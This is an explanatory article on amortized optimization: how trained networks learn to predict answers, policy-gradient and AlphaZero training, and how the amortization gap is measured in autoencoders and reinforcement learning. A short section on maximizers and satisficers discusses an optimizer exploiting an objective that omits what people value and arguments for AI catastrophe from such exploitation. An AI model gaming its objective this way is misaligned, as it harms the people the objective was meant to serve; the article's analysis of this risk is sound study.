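# Trained neural policies as amortized optimizers, and the amortization gap

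## Optimizers, policies and the question of satisficing

Amortized optimization is the practice of training a model on many related problems so that it can predict the answer to a new one directly, without searching for it. Neural networks that play games, steer robots or write text work at least partly in this way. Training takes a great deal of computation, but afterwards the network responds to each new situation with a quick learned guess, which usually falls somewhat short of the best available answer. The size and causes of this shortfall matter to the debate about AI risk, because some well-known arguments for catastrophe concern machines that pursue whatever goal they have as far as possible.

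### Problems that come in families

An optimization problem consists of a set of candidate answers and an objective, a function that scores them. Many such problems come in families that share the same kind of objective but differ in their particulars. For a courier with thirty parcels to deliver, the candidates are the possible orders of the stops, and the objective is the total driving time. The next day, the courier faces the same task with other addresses. The addresses are the context, which determines the problem to solve and which the courier cannot change.

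Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, writes the whole family in one line:

y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

The context is x, a candidate answer is y, and the objective is f. "Argmin" means the candidate at which f is smallest, not the smallest value itself, so y*(x) is the best answer for context x. The semicolon separates y, which the solver can vary, from x, which is fixed. When f measures something good, such as profit, the solver looks for the argmax, which is the same as the argmin of −f.

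A chess position fits the same formula. The context is the board and the side to move, the candidates are the legal moves (typically about thirty), and the objective is the chance of winning after each move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) defines the best move this way, as the argmax over legal moves of a win percentage. Nobody can compute the true winning chances of most positions, so the paper uses percentages from Stockfish 16, at that time the strongest chess engine. The function a system optimizes is often, as here, an estimate of what people care about.

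### Solving afresh and learning the map

A direct optimizer starts searching for a solution when it receives a problem. A route planner, for example, takes today's addresses, tries an order, and keeps each change that reduces the driving time, until it finds no more improvements or runs out of time. Tomorrow it starts a new search without reusing today's work. *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this kind of optimization "direct".

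The alternative is to learn the map y* from contexts to best answers. A courier with twenty years' experience can put the day's addresses in a sensible order at a glance, drawing on thousands of earlier rounds. A model that does the equivalent is an amortized optimizer. Amos calls it fully amortized if it never uses the objective after training. A semi-amortized model also uses the objective while it answers, usually over several steps.

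Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, give a toy case in which the map is easy to see. In the notation used here, the objective is

f(y; x) = log((3 − x)² + 100(y − x²)² + 1)

and the task is to make it as small as possible by choosing y. Only the middle term contains y. That term is never negative, and it vanishes when y equals x², so the best answer is always y*(x) = x². A direct optimizer that met the context x = 1.5 would try one value of y after another until it closed in on 2.25, and it would have to repeat the hunt for x = 1.6. Anyone who knows the rule squares the number and is done.

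Real problems seldom have a rule that short. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues cite a 1973 theorem by Brown and Purves, which states that under mild conditions there is a single rule that gives the best answer for every context. The theorem does not supply the rule, and a neural network with limited size and training will normally learn only an approximation to it. The resulting loss in the objective is the amortization gap.

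In chess, amortization can move computation from play to training. To build their training set, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate 15.3 billion position-move pairs, which would have taken about 8,864 days (24 years) without parallelism. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict those evaluations. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction, without examining replies or further continuations. Memory alone cannot explain its play, since almost every new game soon reaches positions absent from the training data.

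The approach is also used outside games. *Amortized Neural Optimization for Pre-Layout Signal Integrity Design Space Exploration* (2026) applies it to circuit design, where engineers must choose settings that let a signal pass cleanly along a given channel. The usual tools run a new search for each channel. The paper replaces them with a network that takes a description of the channel and returns near-optimal settings in a single pass.

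### Where the word comes from

Zammit-Mangion and colleagues quote the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of amortization, "gradually writing off the initial cost of an asset", and illustrate it with the language model BLOOM. Training BLOOM took 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, about what 72 Australian households use in a year. Once trained, it could produce a passage of text on a single processor using far less energy than boiling water for a cup of tea.

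The term entered machine learning through statistical inference, which works out hidden causes from observations. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used "amortized inference" for algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) applied the idea to people. Standard inference algorithms are memoryless, meaning that answering the same question a second time takes as much effort as the first. Human perception does not seem to work like that. The paper's example is a blotchy black-and-white picture that most people cannot make out at first. After they have found the dalmatian in it, they see the dog immediately whenever they look again.

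They tested the idea with a puzzle about military officers whom an enemy is trying to bribe. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if the superior officer has defected and 0.3 if the superior has stayed loyal. In the first experiment, 146 participants used what they knew about some officers to judge whether another had defected. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. When people met the easier question first, their answer to it predicted their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When the harder question came first, the correlation was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second experiment found that people also answered the harder question faster when the easier one had come first. The correlation of 0.28 is weak, and this kind of reuse amounts to storing a partial result. A trained network has the harder task of handling contexts that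 were not in its training data.

Other fields had developed the same technique without calling it amortization. Amos notes that researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from trial and reward, had long trained networks to predict good actions because their systems had to act fast. The tutorial united these separate traditions under one definition.

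### What amortization saves

The best-known figure for the saving comes from Amos and is for a variational autoencoder, in which one network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short code and another rebuilds the image from it. The optimization problem for each image is to find the distribution over codes that best balances faithful reconstruction against simplicity. On a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits, the trained encoder produced its answers in about 0.4 milliseconds. Adam, a standard optimizer that improves an answer in small steps, took about 8 seconds to reach the same quality from scratch. Amos gives the ratio as 25,000 (the rounded times work out to 20,000). Training the encoder involves solving such problems over and over, so a run that takes a few hours would take months if Adam solved each one.

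Adam is a general-purpose method, and a solver built for the particular problem might reduce the ratio. The ratio also leaves out the computation needed for training. Suppose training takes T units of computation, solving one problem directly takes d, and one pass through the network takes a. Amortization then takes less computation overall once the number of problems exceeds T/(d − a). For a single problem, solving it directly makes more sense. In an example from Zammit-Mangion and colleagues, a NASA satellite that measures carbon dioxide records about a million light spectra a day, and each spectrum needs its own optimization, so amortization soon saves computation overall.

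### Policies, critics and search

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In modern systems the rule is usually a neural network, and the raw policy is the network's unmodified output from one pass. The reward is a number the system receives at each step, such as the distance a robot has just covered. The return is the sum of future rewards, often with later rewards counted for less. A policy should choose actions by their return, since a move that loses a piece now but wins the game later has a poor immediate reward and a good return.

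Since the return lies in the future, the system has to estimate it. A critic, also known as a Q-function, is a learned estimate of the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Once there is a critic Q, choosing an action becomes an optimization problem of the kind already described:

best action in state x = argmax over actions u of Q(x, u)

Many reinforcement-learning methods train a policy network to predict the action that a critic scores highest, so Amos classes them as amortized optimization. One of the tutorial's examples is a simulated humanoid with a state of 45 numbers and an action of 17 joint torques. The trained policy was about 1,000 times faster than maximizing the critic afresh in every state. The critic is itself a neural network with errors, so the action it scores highest may not be the one that works best for the humanoid.

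The same description can be applied to language models. Amos's slides *Amortized optimization-based reasoning and AI* treat the prompt as the context, the response as the candidate answer and the quality of the response as the objective. They compare solving from scratch to slow thinking and predicting the solution to fast thinking. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of how to train models to give short correct answers, treats a single pass through a network as a stored approximation to deliberation done during training. On this view, long chains of reasoning at the time of the question are inference that has not been amortized. DatologyAI presents this as an analogy. Few language models are trained against a single function that measures quality, so the formula fits them more loosely than it fits the humanoid.

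Search means generating candidates for the problem at hand, scoring them, and using the scores to decide what to keep or try next. Chess programs usually search a tree of their own moves, the opponent's replies, their answers to those, and so on. Search can also be much simpler. *GoldenStart* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method, takes as its ideal a procedure that draws N random starting points, turns each into an action, and keeps the action the critic scores highest. The expected critic score cannot be lower than that of a single draw, because the best of N scores at least as high as any one of them, but this does not guarantee the same for the actual return. The method then amortizes the search by training a model to predict good starting points directly.

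Much of the evidence on what search adds comes from chess, where researchers measure playing strength in Elo. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation, gives the formula. If players have ratings A and B, the expected score of the player rated A is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of 76%, as ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* explains. Only differences between ratings carry information, and only among players who belong to the same pool. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess and 2299 against other programs on the same site. In a tournament among programs it reached 2299, while Stockfish, searching for 50 milliseconds on each legal move, reached 2711. By the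 formula, a lead of 412 points means that Stockfish should take about 91 points out of 100. The formula is an idealization, too. FIDE found that the results of human games had drifted away from it, and in March 2024 the federation compressed its rating scale to bring the two back into line.

### Maximizers, satisficers and the stakes

A maximizer chooses the option with the highest score, however small its lead over the next best. A satisficer accepts any option above some threshold and does not prefer better ones beyond it. A noisy maximizer aims for the best option but misses it through error, like a courier who wants the shortest route but orders the stops at a glance and loses four minutes. The courier would probably take more care if the four minutes mattered more. A trained network that regularly gets 95% of the best possible score could look like a satisficer, but it may be neither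 a satisficer nor a noisy maximizer, since its errors need not shrink when the stakes rise.

The difference matters when an objective leaves something out. Suppose the courier's firm scores rounds by driving time alone and forgets to require that the parcels arrive. The best round then leaves the van at the depot. An action like this, which scores very high without doing what the objective was meant to reward, is an exploit. Some arguments for AI catastrophe rest on the same mechanism at a larger scale, in which a sufficiently powerful optimizer, given an objective that omits part of what people value, finds the extreme point where the omission does the most harm.

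*deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* traces this picture to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and says that it describes a direct optimizer of unbounded power. With more computation, such a system can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. An amortized optimizer generalizes from the solutions in its training data, so the essay argues that its behaviour should stay closer to them. A network trained on ordinary delivery rounds is unlikely to propose the parked van, but one trained by trial and error on the faulty score might find it early and keep repeating it. The essay also acknowledges that a network might learn to search internally. Many systems already combine the two methods by design. AlphaGo, the Go program, used networks to suggest moves and a tree search to choose among them.

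## How a network is trained to solve many problems at once

A direct optimizer adjusts one answer until it is good. Training an amortized optimizer adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its answer in every context. Each training step takes a batch of contexts, computes the network's answer ŷ(x) to each context x, scores the answers with a formula called the loss, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. All contexts share the same parameters, so a change that improves the answer for one delivery round also alters the answers for other rounds. This sharing allows the network to handle rounds that were not in its training data.

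The choice of loss decides what the network computes by the end of training, and some losses never refer to the objective at all.

### Copying known solutions

The simplest loss measures the distance from a solution that somebody has already found. Amos calls this regression-based learning. It chooses the parameters that minimize

average over x of ‖y*(x) − ŷ(x)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the components of the two answers. When the solutions are an expert's recorded actions, the method goes by the name of behavioural cloning. When they come from a slower program, as with the chess networks that learned from Stockfish's evaluations, it is a form of distillation.

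Regression doesn't evaluate f during training, which helps when each evaluation requires running a whole simulation. But it penalizes all errors of the same size equally. For example, f(y) = y₁² + 100y₂² has its minimum at (0, 0). The answers (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are equally far from the minimum, but f is 0.01 at the first and 1 at the second. If a network is too small to get both components right, regression doesn't push it toward the error that increases f less.

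The solutions used for training must also be computed. Nguyen, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Thrills*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since one must solve the task many times to train a network meant to replace the solver. For one of their test problems, a numerical solver took 28,118 seconds to produce 7,000 accurate solutions, while training the network on them took 190 seconds.

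### A problem with two best answers

Regression has a worse difficulty when a context has more than one solution. Consider

f(y) = (y² − 1)²

which is zero at y = −1 and at y = +1 and positive everywhere else. Suppose half of the recorded solutions are −1 and half are +1. The average squared distance from them is

½(y − 1)² + ½(y + 1)² = y² + 1

which is smallest at y = 0. There f equals 1, and no answer between the two solutions is worse. If 70% of the recorded solutions are +1, the regression answer moves to 0.4, where f is still about 0.71.

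With unlimited data and capacity, regression on squared distance gives the average of the demonstrated solutions for each context. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Settling*, states as a theorem that if the average of two valid answers is invalid, a bigger network trained with the same loss will still return that invalid average. He demonstrates this with 100 contexts that each had two obstacle-free routes, and the average of the two routes hit an obstacle every time. He built the contexts to isolate this mechanism, so the result doesn't show how often real problems have this structure. *Amortized Optimization for Calibrating Stochastic Social Simulators* (2026) describes the same difficulty in recovering a simulator's settings from its output. If several settings produce the same output, the training labels contradict one another.

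One remedy is to have the network output probabilities over answers and train it to give the recorded answers high probability. The loss is the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the network assigns to answer y in context x. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that minimizing this loss with unlimited data amounts to matching the distribution of the demonstrations. In the example, the network would answer −1 half the time and +1 half the time, and f would be zero on every try. It would also copy mistakes, so if a tenth of the demonstrations were the wrong answer 0, a tenth of its answers would be 0 too. Language models are first trained this way, with the text so far as the context and the next token (a word or part of one) as the answer.

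Averaging distinct solutions can make a regression policy fail, but the standard robotics benchmarks studied so far seldom contain states where this happens. Robotics researchers had long supposed that averaging was regression's main weakness in their field. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared regression policies on 28 standard tasks with policies that generate a distribution of actions, using the same architectures for both. The generative policies won by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand precision, such as inserting a part. On three tasks, the study also replaced the generative policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples, which should sharply reduce success if the samples fall into separate groups. Success fell only from 97% to 95%, from 99% to 97% and from 80% to 76%. Datres and colleagues likewise found few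 states with several distinct demonstrated actions in standard simulation benchmarks.

### Following the objective

Objective-based training does without known solutions. It chooses the parameters that minimize

average over x of f(ŷ(x); x)

so the network's answer counts as good exactly when it scores well. To lower this loss, training combines two slopes by the chain rule: how f changes when the answer moves, and how the answer moves when a parameter changes. The first slope is what a direct optimizer would use to improve the answer itself. Here the improvement goes into the shared parameters, where it also affects other contexts.

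In the two-solution example, the slope of f is 4y(y² − 1). If the network's answer starts at 0.1 and each step moves it against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size, it goes to 0.14, 0.19, 0.27 and on towards 1. If it starts at −0.1, it goes towards −1. Either way, f falls towards zero. An answer that starts at exactly 0 stays there because the slope is zero, but the smallest disturbance would move it away.

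With unlimited data and capacity, a network can give each context its own answer, so the average objective is lowest when every training context gets its best answer. Gradient descent may not get there, because it can stop in a local optimum, which is better than nearby answers but not all distant ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of loss, first training a network to copy a few approximate solutions from a solver they had stopped early, then training it on the objective. On a problem with 100 variables and 100 constraints, where lower is better, copying alone gave an average objective of 22.49. A network with a built-in repair step for the constraints reached −0.73 when trained on the objective from a random start, but results varied widely between runs. When it first learned to copy the approximate solutions, it reached −3.28, and the runs agreed closely. The numerical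 solver averaged −2.40. The network could beat the solver because the problem has many local optima, and a solver can get stuck in them too.

Actor-critic methods, which train a policy to predict the action that a critic scores highest, are objective-based in this sense. Their training problem is

maximize over the policy's parameters: average over states x of Q(x, policy(x))

Training alternates between fitting the critic to the rewards that the current policy collects and adjusting the policy to raise the critic's score. In the limit, the policy chooses the action that the critic scores highest in each state that appears in training.

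Many actor-critic methods add a bonus for randomness. The ideal policy then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(x, u)/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. The best action is the most likely choice but isn't always picked, and an action that scores α higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, note that the usual policy network of this type gives a single estimate per state. If the critic rates two separate regions of actions highly, the network covers one and leaves the other unexplored.

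### Learning from sampled rewards

Many objectives have no slope to follow. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and the result does not vary smoothly with the placing of a stone. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method called REINFORCE that needs only the rewards of actions the policy has tried. The policy samples an action u in state x and receives a return R. Training then moves the parameters by a small multiple of

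(R − b) × ∇ log π(u | x)

where ∇ log π(u | x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make u more likely, and b is a baseline such as the average return. An action that did better than the baseline becomes more likely, and one that did worse becomes less likely. Single updates are noisy, but their average follows the gradient of the expected reward, hence the name "policy gradient". Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*, showed that a learned critic can help to estimate this gradient, and that a version of the method converges to a locally optimal policy.

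The limit is easiest to study when the policy stores a separate number for each action in each state and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the change in each number as proportional to

d(x) × π(u | x) × A(x, u)

Here d(x) measures how often the policy visits state x, and A(x, u), the advantage, is how much better action u is than the policy's average in that state. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, the policy converges to the optimal one, and the remaining shortfall after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. The optimal policy puts all its probability on best actions, which the stored numbers can achieve only by growing to infinity (*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, 2019).

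The constant can be enormous because the update contains the factor π(u | x). Leaving aside d, an action that the policy already takes half the time, with an advantage of 0.1, gets an update of 0.05. An action with an advantage of 10 and a probability of one in a million gets 0.00001, which is 5,000 times smaller. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) also attributes slow training to a near-zero probability on the best action. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves that on some problems the time to converge grows exponentially, even with the exact gradient. A real system learns from samples, so it would have to try the one-in-a-million action before it could learn anything from it. A method that is guaranteed to find the best answer in the limit can therefore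 miss it for the whole of any practical training run.

### The AlphaZero loop

Tree search can find better moves than sampling from the policy. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses search during training, a method its predecessor AlphaGo Zero introduced. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues start with a network with random parameters. For any position, it outputs a probability p(u) for each move and a number v that estimates who will win.

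In each position of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation walks down the tree of possible continuations, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

Q(u) + U(u), with U(u) proportional to p(u)/(1 + N(u))

N(u) counts the earlier visits to the move, and Q(u) is the average evaluation of the positions those visits reached. At first the choice depends mainly on the network's probabilities. As visits accumulate, the bonus U shrinks and the choice depends mainly on the evaluations. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the result updates the averages along the path.

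The program then turns the visit counts into probabilities s(u), proportional to N(u)^(1/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the most visited move dominates, and samples its move from them. At the end of the game, with the winner recorded as z = +1 or −1, training minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ s(u) log p(u) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the evaluation towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. If the network gives a move a probability of 5% and the search makes 800 of its 1,600 visits to that move, the target with τ = 1 is 50%. After training, the network gives the move a higher probability, so the next search can use its simulations to explore what comes after it.

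In each update of this loop, the network learns to imitate the probabilities produced by a search that uses the network itself, so its teacher improves whenever it does. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the search's visit counts approximate the policy that maximizes the expected Q minus a penalty for straying from the network's own probabilities. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) notes that the two agree as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Because the penalty applies only to differences from the latest network, the policy can move as far from its starting point over many rounds as the evaluations favor. If the loop converges, the search no longer changes the policy.

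### Amortized does not mean imitative

AlphaGo Zero's designers also trained a network of the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, and AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer corner sequences that Go players had not known. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to freedom from the limits of human knowledge.

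Both networks are amortized optimizers, one trained to imitate human experts and the other trained to win. The human-trained network fits well with the Conjecture essay's expectation that an amortized optimizer stays close to the solutions in its training data. A network that learns from reward is trained on its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more common, whether or not a person would have produced them.

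Many systems combine the two kinds of training. The policy network of the original AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then improved by policy gradient. The imitation stage keeps some influence in such a system because it determines which actions start reward training with a non-negligible probability. An action that no human demonstrator would take starts with a probability near zero, where the updates are tiny. Reward training can therefore leave a policy close to its demonstrations for a long time because of slow learning and limited exploration, even though the objective does not reward staying close to them.

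### Conditions for success

According to Amos's tutorial, amortization has worked when the objective is smooth, with a single solution for each context and few poor local optima. The two-solution example shows one reason a single solution helps. If a network outputs −1 in some contexts and +1 in neighbouring ones, it must jump between them, and networks fit sharp jumps badly. An output partway through the jump lies near 0, where f is at its worst.

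The range of contexts should also be limited. An encoder amortizes inference only over the images in its dataset, and a robot's policy covers only the situations that arise in its environment. Finally, the system that uses the network's answers should tolerate poor ones, especially early in training. Reinforcement learning does, because a new policy's poor actions help it explore.

Amortization fails when contexts vary too much, the solution changes too irregularly between them, or the task needs more accuracy than a single prediction provides. A well-behaved objective is not enough to prevent failure. In *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026), a one-pass network did substantially worse than learned multi-step methods on convex problems, which have no poor local optima.

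Amos also warns that amortization does not make intractable problems solvable, at least not without further insight, because most successes are on problems that ordinary methods could already solve one at a time. Go is a partial exception. One extra stone can change the best move completely, and no solver could supply correct answers, so the training loop had to generate its own targets. The tutorial deals with continuous problems, and its list of warnings is best read as experience with those.

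Its practical advice is to check the network's answers and pass the bad ones to a slower solver. This works for an equation, where anyone can substitute the answer and see how far off it is. A policy's answers can seldom be checked this way. Nobody can verify that a Go move is the best one, and the critic that might check a robot's actions has errors of its own.

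## What the amortization gap measures

Amortization is one of several reasons a network's answer can be worse than the best possible one. Researchers first separated these causes in variational autoencoders, where the objective is precisely defined and a slower optimizer can compute an answer for comparison.

### Two gaps in one encoder

In a variational autoencoder the context is an image x, and the encoder answers with a distribution q over the short codes that might have produced it. The objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is the evidence lower bound or ELBO. It obeys the identity

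log p(x) = ELBO(q; x) + KL(q ‖ true posterior)

Here p(x) is the probability that the whole model gives to the image, and the true posterior is the distribution over codes that an exact calculation would yield. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q lies from that distribution. It is never negative, so log p(x) is a ceiling for the ELBO. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call the distance below the ceiling the inference gap. They divide it at q*, the distribution that scores highest among all those of the permitted form:

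log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)]

The bracket on the left is the approximation gap and the one on the right is the amortization gap.

The approximate posterior is usually a separate bell curve for each component of the code, so the encoder outputs only means and spreads. Suppose the true posterior consists of two equal bell curves far apart. The best single bell curve covers one of them and misses the other, which leaves an approximation gap of log 2, or about 0.69 nats (1 bit). If the encoder puts its bell curve somewhere between the two, the total gap is larger, and the excess is the amortization gap.

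To measure the gap, Cremer and colleagues had to find q* for one image at a time. They froze the trained model, set the encoder aside, and started from a standard bell curve that ignored the image. The optimizer Adam then adjusted the means and spreads for that image alone. After every 100 steps they compared the average ELBO with the best average so far, and they stopped after ten checks without improvement. This was slow enough that they used only 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and 100 from a simplified version of CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). The results, in nats per image, were:

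| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

Amortization accounts for 48% of the loss on digits, 58% on clothing and 72% on photographs. The gap in nats can also be read as file size, because a variational autoencoder can compress files. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, note that the average compressed length is roughly the negative of the ELBO. By that estimate, the encoder's imperfect answers add about 2 bits to each compressed digit and account for 54 of the roughly 1,250 bits in each compressed photograph.

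When Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units, the amortization gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap did not shrink.

The two gaps are not independent, however. In another experiment on MNIST, they kept the rest of the model fixed and retrained a very weak encoder with no hidden layers. With a bell curve, its amortization gap was 43.22 nats and its approximation gap was 1.91. A more flexible distribution should mainly have reduced the approximation gap, which fell to 0.43. But the amortization gap fell much further, to 12.86, because the parameters that shape the more flexible distribution also gave the encoder more capacity. When the rest of the model is not held fixed, it also learns to produce true posteriors that a bell curve can match, which is partly why the approximation gaps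 in the table are small.

### A narrower use of the name

Some later papers use "amortization gap" for only part of this quantity. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) reserves it for the loss caused by the limited range of functions that the network can represent. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026), a convergence analysis of autoencoders that estimate hidden parameters for each individual in a population, does the same and calls the rest, which better training could remove, the "optimization gap". Suppose the best bell curves score −90 on average, the network's best parameter setting would score −91, and the trained network scores −93. Cremer and colleagues would report an amortization gap of 3, while the 2026 paper would report an amortization gap of 1 and an optimization gap of 2.

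The distinction matters when deciding whether to enlarge a network or train it longer. The wider quantity is easier to measure because it requires only the best answer for each context, while the narrower one requires the network's best possible parameters, which nobody can normally find.

### Contexts the network has not seen

The gaps in the table were measured on training images. A network can give good answers on those images and worse ones on new images, even if they are of the same kind. Cremer and colleagues saw signs of this in 2018. The approximation gap was about the same on training and held-out images, but the encoder overfitted more than the rest of the model. A larger encoder also did worse on held-out images than a more flexible form did.

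Zhang and colleagues call this effect the amortized inference generalization gap. They define it as the average difference, over the whole population of images, between the ELBO with the best q for each image and the ELBO with the trained encoder's q. To estimate it on MNIST, they froze the rest of the model and retrained the encoder on the test images. As training went on, test performance kept getting worse with the original encoder but barely changed with the retrained one, so most of the overfitting was in the encoder. This method may miss some of the gap, because the retrained encoder is still a network and may not give the best q for each image. It also can't be used as a remedy, because the test images aren't available beforehand in practice, so they instead trained the encoder on a mixture of real images and images generated by the model. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*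 (2023) found a similar benefit from training on samples from a separate image generator.

Making the encoder less precise can also reduce the inference gap on new images. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the encoder's input during training, which forces it to produce similar outputs for similar images. The inference gap on test images fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on object silhouettes, but rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56, on handwritten characters from many alphabets. So an encoder that follows the training optima less closely can come closer to the optima for new images, though it doesn't always.

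### Information the network never receives

Some of the loss comes from information missing from the network's input. Suppose a courier has the same addresses on two days, but the bridge is closed on one and the tunnel on the other. The bridge and tunnel routes each take 60 minutes when open and 100 when closed, and a long detour always takes 75. A network that sees only the addresses should choose the detour, since the other routes average 80. If it also saw the closures, it could choose a 60-minute route every day. A larger network or longer training would not remove the extra 15 minutes.

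Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, call this loss the conditioning gap. They study models of sequences, where designers often show the network only past observations although the correct answer also depends on later ones. The network must give the same answer to all cases with the same past observations, and that answer can be a poor compromise for each of them. Bayer and colleagues treat this loss as a third gap, separate from the approximation and amortization gaps. Someone who compares the network's answer with one optimized separately for each case, using full information, will count the loss as part of the amortization gap.

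A network can also receive all the information and discard some of it. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) analyzes networks that read n measurements, predict the values in between, and estimate the uncertainty. Many of these networks reduce the measurements to a simple average of their features. The correct uncertainty depends on averages of products of features, which a simple average does not determine. In the simplest case, the resulting gap is about 1/(8n) nats for large n, even if the network uses the average optimally. Including the products in the summary reduces the gap to the order of 1/n².

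### The gap for a policy

Marino and colleagues carried the definition over to reinforcement learning. The context is now a state x. The objective J(π; x) is the critic's average score for the actions that the policy π would choose there, plus any bonus for randomness. The permitted form is usually a bell curve over each component of the action, such as the torque at one joint. If π_net is the network's distribution and π̂ is the one of the same form with the highest J in that state, then

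J(π_net; x) ≤ J(π̂; x)

and the amortization gap is the difference between the two sides.

This definition does not include the true return. The comparison policy π̂ is the best policy of the same form according to the critic. A network that reproduced π̂ in every state would have an amortization gap of zero, even if the critic were badly wrong and the policy lost every game. A small gap shows that the network optimizes the critic well, but it is little evidence of how well the network plays.

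### The whole shortfall

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked what limits policies that learn from a fixed record of past behavior. They identified three possible causes: errors in the critic, failure to extract the best policy from the critic, and failure to generalize to the states the policy reaches when it runs. If all three steps were perfect, the policy would be optimal, so any shortfall must come from at least one of them. The limits of the policy's form fall under extraction in this division, but they are worth listing separately.

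A chain of four policies makes the division exact. Let R stand for true return, π* for the best possible policy, and π_Q for the policy that always takes the action the critic scores highest. Then

R(π*) − R(π_net) = [R(π*) − R(π_Q)] + [R(π_Q) − R(π̂)] + [R(π̂) − R(π_net)]

The brackets give, in order, the loss from the critic's errors, from the policy's form (including any deliberate randomness), and from amortization. The equation always holds because the middle terms cancel. The first bracket is never negative because no policy beats π*. Either of the other two can be negative because π_Q and π̂ maximize the critic's score, not the true return.

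The amortization loss can be divided further into the loss in familiar states and the additional loss in new ones. If a policy loses 2 points to amortization in states like those in its training data and 5 points in new states, generalization accounts for 3 of the 5.

Park and colleagues tried to separate these parts on six simulated tasks, including maze navigation and tool use. They measured the distance between the policy's actions and an expert policy's actions in three sets of states: training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and states the policy reached by itself. When the policies then continued learning from new experience, the error in the states they reached themselves fell on many tasks, while the other two errors stayed flat. That error also predicted performance best of the three. This suggests that on such tasks the policies were already about as good as the method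 could make them in familiar states, and lost most of their return elsewhere. But the distance between actions doesn't directly measure lost return because, as with the regression loss, two errors of the same size can reduce return by very different amounts.

### When closing the gap hurts

Suppose a state has two actions. The critic scores them 10 and 8, but their true values are 5 and 8. The network picks the second.

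A policy network can choose the best action even when the critic scores another action 2 points higher. The network's amortization gap is then 2, but its shortfall from optimal play is zero. If the best action has a true return of 8 and the other has a true return of 5, the critic's error lowers the return by 3 points for a policy that maximizes the critic's score, and the network's failure to maximize that score recovers those 3 points. Better training of the network, or a search over the critic's scores, would close the gap but lower the true return from 8 to 5.

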